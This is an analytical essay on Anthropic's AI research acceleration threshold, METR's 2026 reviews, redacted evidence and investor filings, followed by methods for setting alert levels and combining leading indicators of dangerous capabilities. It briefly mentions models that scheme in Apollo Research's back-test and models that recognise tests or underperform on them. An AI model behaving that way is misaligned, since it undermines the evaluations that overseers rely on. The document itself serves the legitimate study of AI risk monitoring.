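Anthropic's alert about AI research is much better documented, mainly because METR examined the company's evidence repeatedly during 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the concern that AI systems which greatly speed up AI development could cause extreme and risky capabilities to emerge suddenly. Faster progress would also shorten the warning from other indicators, since lead time shrinks as the doubling time shortens.

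*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe, or expect, as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. AI, rather than extra staff or computation, must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

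Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a project takes five days, two of human work and three of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work 12 times as fast, the project still takes almost 3.2 days, so the pace rises by less than 60%. The real effect could be larger if AI also designs better experiments, or smaller if the extra projects compete for the same computers.

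"Normal" progress is harder to define. Anthropic compares its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Nobody can observe the first baseline once researchers use AI every day. The second depends on when AI's help became significant, which people can also disagree about.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls this an early warning threshold. The name fits because a company can double its pace without harming anyone. The danger comes later, if AI systems improve their successors faster than people can understand the new systems and add safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that Anthropic's threshold definitions have become more specific. This makes the latest judgements easier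 to check but harder to compare with earlier ones.

### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own employees used the model. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence was inadequate.

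METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Its own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Such evidence can support a judgement about a model already in use, but it comes too late to warn anyone about that model.

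METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Researchers could double their pace with AI assistance while still doing essential parts of the work themselves, and a test for full automation would not detect this. METR therefore asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could serve as an earlier indicator. Anthropic was already collecting some such evidence, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a non-public supplement that included results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

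### One model above the trend line

The next sign came in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 5.8 points above the trend line of earlier Anthropic models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online essay *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic calculated the recent trend to be either 1.86 or 4.28 times as steep as the old one, depending on where the company placed the break between them.

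An acceleration was only one possible explanation for both figures. Todd suggested that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring progress forward without making later progress faster. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which is some evidence that the model was much larger. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the earlier trend, according to Anthropic's account in *Over eight months of progress in two*.

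Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. If its account is right, the jump did not count towards the threshold, however large it was. But the interviews covered advances that people could identify and remember, so they would be less likely to reveal many small time savings spread across the company.

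### August: below two or about two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The tests could no longer show that models lacked important research skills, so Anthropic's case for a low rating depended more on the pace of progress.

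Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. It was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 had other causes, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If people alone produced the faster progress of 2025, then that faster pace is the baseline AI has to double.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than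 two".

METR's argument is stronger. No measurement of research speed is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the result seem clearer than it was. Anthropic had a reason to favor a figure below two, since it thought its estimate was too high, but it could have given readers both the estimate and the reason.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it by then.

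METR evaluated Anthropic's models again in September, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to the model for ten business days and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policy, so the evaluation was not an outside check on the alert, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

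### METR's assessment in November

METR's largest study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computation, internal forecasts and about 15 interviews. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Its central finding was that Anthropic's scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

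From this and the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this figure was very uncertain.

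These estimates can put Anthropic on either side of its threshold, depending on the baseline. If its pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic would then meet the threshold of a factor of two when compared with its past, but it would be only about 1.7 times as fast as its staff could now be without AI. This arithmetic is crude because the effects of AI and of other improvements may not simply add up. More data on benchmark scores would not resolve the disagreement, which is about which baseline to use.

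The 1.9 figure could also be too high. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani describe METR's concern that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade, as opposed to messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace is a tenth faster than its pace in those years, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.7.

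METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated progress. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects were growing. Further automation could also speed up progress. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this finding.

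### Why a ratio of growth rates comes late

A change in a growth rate is hard to see at first because the change has barely affected the level. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year and starts rising by 24 points a year. After two months, the newest model is only 2 points above the old trend line, and after six months it is 6 points above. A single unusual model can land that far from the line without any change in the trend, as Mythos Preview might have done.

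Evaluators therefore have to wait for several models and fit a new line through them. If n models arrive at equal intervals of g years and typically scatter around the line by σ points, the standard error of the new growth rate is:

standard error = (σ/g) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

Dividing this by the old growth rate gives the error in the ratio. The table assumes that the true pace has doubled from 12 to 24 points a year, that a new model arrives every two months starting at the moment of the change, and that the models scatter by 2 points. The last column gives the 95% interval when the estimated ratio is exactly 2.

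| Models since the change | Months since the change | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 12 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

After four months, the evaluators can't tell whether the pace has doubled or stayed the same, and after a year they still can't tell a doubling from a 70% increase. These invented figures understate the difficulty, because they assume that the evaluators know exactly what the old rate was and when it changed. METR knew neither, and its interval after about a year was somewhat wider than the one in this example.

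Testing more models reduces the error less than testing over a longer period. If a developer tests twice as many models over the same period, the error falls by only about 30%. If it keeps the same interval between models and tests for twice as long, the error falls by about 65%. Testing extra checkpoints of the same model would help even less than testing more models, because those checkpoints share most of the model's quirks.

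A one-off jump can also look like a faster trend. If a better training method adds 6 points at once and the index then rises at its old rate, the newest model six months later is 6 points above the old trend line, just as it would be if the pace had doubled. A year after the change, the newest model is still 6 points above the line if there was a one-off jump, but 12 points above if the pace doubled. In April, Anthropic had only one model far above the line, so it could not have determined which had happened.

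Comparing whole years adds another delay. If the pace doubles overnight, progress over the latest 12 months will be only 1.5 times normal after six months and twice normal after a full year. The average also understates the current pace when the rise is gradual, since a steady rise over 12 months to 2.8 times the old pace gives an average of 1.9 times. METR's estimate therefore doesn't rule out a current pace well above twice the old one, although the acceleration in late 2025 may have been an early jump, which would put the current pace closer to the average.

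Research takes time to show up in a model's scores. Employees must use an AI system to find an improvement, test it, include it in a training run and evaluate the result. Zinner writes of Anthropic's threshold that the research behind faster progress is over by the time the progress shows in a benchmark trend.

People outside the company see the trend later still. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that METR was able to include, whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document it published with that model. Adding data from newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone with only the public models could reasonably have seen a single step up at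 Mythos and no change in the rate of progress otherwise. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

### Signals from the people doing the work

Employees may notice faster research months before it affects an index. In the spring, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, based on its employees' answers. By October, employees using its best internal model estimated the gain at about 12 times on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

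Those numbers cannot be taken at face value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if even the fourfold figure were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without them, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay treats this as very unlikely and predicts that AI would advance much sooner if it were true.

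METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that employees had put little effort into. A faster employee also doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The rise from one poll to the next may be more informative than the figures themselves, since the same exaggeration could affect both polls. But employees who have just received a better model might be more enthusiastic than usual. METR would have to compare many such polls with later progress to know whether they give any warning.

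Outside forecasters did not clearly anticipate the change. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written extensively on AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR reasoned that research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so a large acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in something else.

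### The November filings

Anthropic gave its most explicit warnings in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to describe the risks. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. At that stage it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

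On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

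The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold by expecting a doubling before it has observed one. This is a reasonable way to deal with the delay in the growth figures. Becoming statistically confident of a doubling might have taken Anthropic many more months, during which AI would have continued to speed up its research. But a determination based on expectations is much harder to check, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

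How much warning this gave depends on when Anthropic crossed the threshold, which remains uncertain. If the 2 November statement counts as the alert and the determination as the crossing, the lead time was eight days. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, the company crossed the threshold at least 118 days before its determination, and the alert came too late to give any warning. If Anthropic is right that no current model meets the threshold, its determination is itself an early warning with a lead time that is still unknown.

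Anthropic's intended response is also only partly in place. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans under the policy to record critical AI-development activity and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models' goals match what people intend. The policy separately includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

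Anthropic was still assessing the data and its implications when it announced the determination. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A warning like this should start preparations that the company has already specified, but Anthropic apparently told investors before it had finished deciding what to do. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic also promised in the filing to keep people involved in AI development even if full automation becomes technically possible, and that it was considering writing this into its policy.

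### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the deletions and state which of its conclusions depended on the missing material. The deletions included forecasts of how future models would score, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its determination five days later.

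ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the deletions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off. He also promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy.

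His argument is strong for descriptions of research methods, which a competitor could copy, but weaker for a forecast score or an estimated growth rate, which reveals much less about how Anthropic achieved the result. A competitor might still learn something from these figures, such as that a certain level of performance is achievable, and outsiders cannot judge how much without seeing what Anthropic removed.

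METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR has some independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

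Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators examine the forecasts without revealing them to competitors. Until Anthropic releases more, by choice or under compulsion, outsiders can check whether the expected acceleration arrives but can't check whether the company had good reason to expect it.

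## Setting alert levels and combining indicators

A developer that lowers its alert level gains lead time but gets more false alarms. Tornado forecasters in the United States face the same choice. Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, studied warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found an abrupt change in 2012, when the weather service apparently began to put more weight on avoiding false alarms. False alarms became less common, but the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016. Average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterwards. The service also shortened its standard warnings in 2012, so a higher alert level may not explain the whole change.

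Better instruments can reduce both misses and false alarms, but changing the alert level reduces one only by increasing the other. To choose a level, a developer has to compare the consequences of a miss with those of a false alarm.

### When preparation is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model will cross the threshold within some period, and C the cost of preparing. Let D be the expected damage if a model crosses and nobody has prepared, and L the part of that damage that preparation would avoid. The expected costs are:

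without preparation: pD

with preparation: C + p(D − L)

Preparation is cheaper when C is less than pL, which gives the cost-loss rule:

prepare if p > C/L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to the boy costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total, so the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If that chance were just over 10% every time the boy cried, almost nine in ten of his warnings would be false, but the villagers would still be right to respond.

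For an AI example, suppose crossing the threshold without safeguards brings a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, the scale of harm Karnofsky used for his tripwires. Safeguards that halve that risk would avoid an expected loss of $500 million. If building them early costs $100 million, C/L is 20%, and the developer should start when it thinks the chance of crossing is above 20%. Most of the damage would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will start too late.

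The rule minimises the average loss, but a society may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protection. Average losses are lowest when the forecaster gives a false warning on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the risk of a very expensive month is lowest when that rate is 23%. On the curve that Stephenson assumes, moving to the higher rate raises the share of hazards with a warning from about 47% to 75%. For catastrophic capabilities, this is a reason to set the alert threshold lower than the simple rule suggests.

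### What an alarm means when crossings are rare

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold within six months, and an indicator fires before 80% of crossings and in 20% of six-month periods without one. In 1,000 such periods, there would be 100 crossings, and the indicator would fire before 80 of them. It would also fire in 180 of the 900 periods without a crossing. Of the 260 alarms, 80 would be correct, so the chance of a crossing after an alarm is about 31%. If the indicator doesn't fire, the chance is 20 in 740, or 2.7%.

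With a cost-loss ratio of 20%, this alarm should change the developer's decision, because it raises the probability from 10%, which is below the ratio, to 31%, which is above it. If the ratio were 40%, the alarm would not justify preparing. If it were 2%, the developer should prepare without waiting for an alarm.

People use "false-alarm rate" for two different numbers. The indicator fires in 20% of the periods without a crossing, and 69% of its alarms are false. A developer that reported only the 20% would make the indicator seem far more trustworthy than it is.

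Stephenson derives the condition under which acting on alarms is better than never acting. If H is the share of crossings in which the indicator fires, F the share of periods without a crossing in which it fires, s the base rate and r the cost-loss ratio, then:

H/F > (r/(1 − r)) × ((1 − s)/s)

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.25, so the indicator is useful. If the base rate were 2%, the right side would be 12.25 and the chance of a crossing after an alarm would be only 7.5%. The indicator would then be no use for deciding on such a burdensome response, though it might justify a less burdensome one.

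The developer needs a base rate, which can come from a trend over time. In a bootstrap forecast, for instance, the share of simulated trend lines that cross the threshold within six months gives a first estimate. The developer must not then count the same trend as a separate indicator, because that would use the same evidence twice.

### Requiring both indicators or accepting either

Combining indicators is easiest with odds. A 10% chance of a crossing is odds of 1 to 9. The first indicator is four times as likely to fire when a crossing follows as when none does (80% against 20%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. If a second, equally good indicator also fires, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%, assuming the two indicators' errors are independent.

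If the developer prepares only when both indicators fire, it catches 64% of crossings (0.8 × 0.8). If it prepares when either fires, it catches 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), but the chance of a crossing when there is an alarm is then only 23%. The last two columns of the table show the average cost per six-month period for two possible costs of preparing, assuming an avoidable loss of $500 million.

| When the developer prepares | Chance of a crossing after an alarm | Crossings missed | Average cost if preparing costs $25 million | Average cost if preparing costs $100 million |
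|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 100% | $50 million | $50 million |
| When one chosen indicator fires | 31% | 20% | $16.5 million | $36 million |
| When both fire | 64% | 36% | $20.5 million | $28 million |
| When either fires | 23% | 4% | $12.5 million | $44 million |
| Always | – | 0% | $25 million | $100 million |

Accepting either alarm and requiring both lead to different decisions only when one indicator fires and the other doesn't. In that case, the alarm multiplies the odds by four and the other indicator's failure to fire divides them by four, so the chance stays at 10%. The developer should therefore act on a single alarm if preparation takes few enough resources to be worthwhile at 10%, and wait for both otherwise.

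### Errors that indicators share

Now suppose that the two indicators give the same answer half the time because something affects both, and are independent the rest of the time. When both fire, the chance of a crossing is 40% instead of 64%. A rule that accepts either alarm misses 12% of crossings instead of 4%. If the indicators always agree, the second adds no information.

Such common errors can be strong among economic indicators. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1992) examined 45 indicators and found that almost all of them failed to forecast the American downturn of 1990. If each had independently had a 20% chance of missing it, so many failures would have been practically impossible. The few that did forecast it had given unclear signals before earlier recessions, so forecasters would have had little reason to trust them. Stock and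 Watson attribute part of their own index's failure to its use of financial variables, because the recession did not follow especially tight monetary policy. Interest rates have also given false recession signals, in 1984, 1994, 2016 and 2022, according to *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026), a post on the economics blog Angry Bear.

AI indicators also share causes of error. Many benchmarks largely measure general capability, as the precursor tests in Apollo Research's back-test did, so five of them may provide little more information than one. Weak elicitation can lower all the scores together, and a model that recognises tests or underperforms on them can make all behavioural indicators less reliable. A developer should therefore gain more from combining different kinds of evidence than from adding another benchmark.

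| Indicator and what it measures | Unit of lead | Longest lead demonstrated | Known misses | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor subskills: success at simpler skills that the capability requires | Calendar time | Up to a year, from the first expert-level hacking challenge to a complete 32-step simulated attack | Some models with low precursor scores schemed in Apollo Research's back-test | Possibly expert-level virology troubleshooting, since a trial a year later found no large benefit for novices |
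| Partial success: steps completed or rare full successes | Calendar time | Less than ten weeks, on the same simulated attack | No systematic count | No systematic count |
| Predictions for larger models: the results of weaker models | Multiple of training computation | About 1,000-fold or more for abilities that smaller models already had; 4.3-fold for one at which they scored near chance | Several abilities grew faster than the formulas predicted | No systematic count |
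| Trends over time: record results by release date | Calendar time | About eight months, when METR's trend of March 2025 predicted task lengths to within three months | AISI underestimated the growth of hacking ability | AI 2027 predicted some results too early |
| Internal measurements: circuits and other signals in the network | Training steps | A median of 10,400 steps, in small networks that grokked | A new training method removed most of that lead | One signal fired in all 10 runs that could not acquire the ability |
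| Developers' public alerts: tests and staff judgement | Calendar time | 57 days, before OpenAI treated a model as High for hacking as a precaution | Anthropic may have met its AI research threshold months before its alert | Google's 2025 alert for hacking, if "a few months" meant three or four |

Both lead times for the simulated attack come from alert levels chosen in hindsight. For now, a reasonable way to combine indicators would be to set the base rate from a trend, then update it with precursor tests and partial success. Measurements of a model's internals would be the most independent indicator to add, but nobody has one for a dangerous capability.

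### Keeping score

The 80% and 20% in the example are invented, and a developer can learn the real figures only by recording how its indicators perform. In *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1989) converted an index of economic indicators into a probability of a turning point in the business cycle, updated it as new readings arrived, and then scored the probabilities. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who always gives a 10% chance of a crossing scores 0.090 on average, while one who gives 31% after an alarm and 2.7% otherwise scores 0.075. The difference measures how much the indicator improves on the base rate alone, which a count of correct alarms would not measure.

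Brooks and Correia's study also shows why the definition of a successful warning matters. Until October 2007, the weather service counted a warning as a success even if forecasters issued it after the tornado had formed. A system that detected every tornado only once it was on the ground would have had a perfect record. Under a similar definition, a developer could claim a successful warning for announcing that a model had already crossed a threshold.

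The service's official average lead time had a different fault, because it counted tornadoes without an advance warning as zero minutes. The average rose for years because forecasters were warning of more tornadoes, although they were not warning any earlier. A developer should therefore report the share of crossings that had a warning separately from the lead time of those warnings.

### Whether false alarms reduce the response

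The cost-loss rule often recommends accepting many false alarms, but people may then stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith add this to the calculation. In their simplest version, the percentage of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters warn, so 30% respond if the alert level is 30%. When preparing costs very little and forecasters give every probability equally often, the best level is about 58%, instead of close to zero. The UK's Met Office used a similar level, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather. But when the event is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the level saves less than 5%, because forecasters are seldom certain enough to persuade anyone.

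Studies of real warnings disagree about how much false alarms reduce people's response. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues) found that it did. In both studies, residents' impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the actual rate, which makes it harder to explain how the actual rate could have affected their behaviour.

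Experiments give clearer evidence that false alarms modestly weaken people's response to warnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people deciding whether to salt roads were less likely to follow advice after nine extra false alarms, which meant that 38 of 56 recommendations to salt had been wrong. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2023), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel randomly assigned people in the UK to more or less accurate forecasts and asked what they would pay for protection. One group received false alarms in almost half of the first nine rounds, compared with 13% for the group with accurate forecasts, and afterwards offered less when warned. However, the probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect than past false alarms.

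These people were making small, repeated decisions, whereas a developer's managers may see only a few alarms a year, each costing millions of dollars to act on. The safest lesson is probably to state a probability with every alarm. Managers who have read "31% within six months" will expect about two in three such alarms to be false, so a false alarm gives them less reason to dismiss the next one.

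### Cheap tests first, costly tests when they fire

A developer can tolerate many false alarms from a test if an alarm only leads to a better test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, works this way. The developer regularly runs cheap benchmarks of general ability, biology, hacking and AI research. It moves on to better, more expensive tests if a model reaches the set score on any benchmark, or if it has specially trained the model on biological or chemical data.

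METR leaves most of the alert scores blank but recommends setting those for dangerous subjects significantly below the scores of both human experts and existing frontier models. For a test of biological laboratory protocols, it lists 38.4% for the average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for the older GPT-4o, so a developer might set the alert at 15%. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking even earlier, by measuring during training how well a model predicts scientific text. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, since the test may be faulty.

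In the resource-intensive stage, evaluators try hard to elicit the model's capabilities and look for necessary skills that it still lacks. They repeat this after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate for the model, it halts further frontier development.

A single alarm in the screening stage should be enough to trigger the more intensive second stage, because a model that screening misses is never examined further. Suppose that the developer runs an intensive evaluation whenever either of the two indicators from the earlier example fires, which happens in 42% of periods. If the evaluation correctly flags 90% of the coming crossings and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases, independently of the screening tests, a final alarm means an 84% chance of a crossing. The two stages together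 miss about 14% of crossings. Requiring both indicators to fire, with no second stage, gave only a 64% chance and missed 36% of crossings. However, the second stage uses up lead time.

ARC Evals (now METR) designed an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause harm by acting on its own. It was meant to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars. Evaluators group tasks by how long they take a person, add up the model's success rates across the groups, and convert the total into a time horizon. If the horizon is under one hour, ARC Evals considers it unlikely that the risk of catastrophe would exceed 0.1% from keeping, using or releasing the model, or from training one with up to four times the effective compute. Frontier models had passed one hour on METR's later scale by 2025, so this test can no longer offer much reassurance about them.

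When an alert is triggered, ARC Evals often recommends pausing to develop more specific tests before adopting safeguards against a risk that may not exist. It wants independent experts to examine the new tests, since a developer under pressure could design them to produce a favorable result.

The summary score can also hide the most worrying results. One of the protocol's imaginary models has a horizon of 9.4 hours and completes 10% of the month-long tasks, while another has a horizon of only 2.8 hours but completes 20%. A developer worried about rare successes on very long tasks should set a separate alert for those tasks.

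### Matching the response to the evidence

The cost-loss rule applies to each protective measure separately, with C as the measure's extra cost and L as the extra loss it would avoid. If L is $500 million, a $10 million measure is worthwhile once the chance of a crossing reaches 2%, a $100 million measure at 20% and a $250 million measure at 50%. In the example, the developer could plan its safeguards and reserve outside experts at the base rate of 10%. It could start building them when one indicator raises the chance to 31%, and delay a release when a second raises it to 64%.

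Reversible measures suit early signals because a false alarm wastes less. A company can move engineers back to other projects or relax limits on internal access, but it can't recover sales lost during a delay. Early planning also shortens the response. With a 300-day response and a 90-day doubling time, the alert had to be set at about 10% of the threshold. If planning cuts the response to 240 days, the alert can rise to about 16%, which should mean fewer false alarms.

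### When to recalibrate

An alert level depends on the models and tests that the developer used to set it. The developer should check the level again after:

- a new training method, which can change the gap between the indicator and the capability, as happened to Howe's combined signal
- better elicitation, which may raise scores on the dangerous task more than on the indicator
- a saturated test, like METR's set of time-horizon tasks in 2026
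- a faster release cycle, which leaves less time to respond before the next model and may bring several models between scheduled tests

Recalibration is easier if the developer also runs the new test on older models, which keeps the record of hits and misses usable. Brooks and Correia did something similar when they applied one definition to 31 years of tornado warnings, although the official definitions had changed in 2007. ARC Evals gives each group of tasks a fixed weight so that adding tasks should not change a model's expected score. METR's template requires a committee to approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and requires the developer to publish them. This makes it harder for a developer to raise an alert level just after a model has reached it. If the developer can't retest older models, it no longer knows how often the indicator is wrong, and should run the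 costly tests on every new model until it knows.
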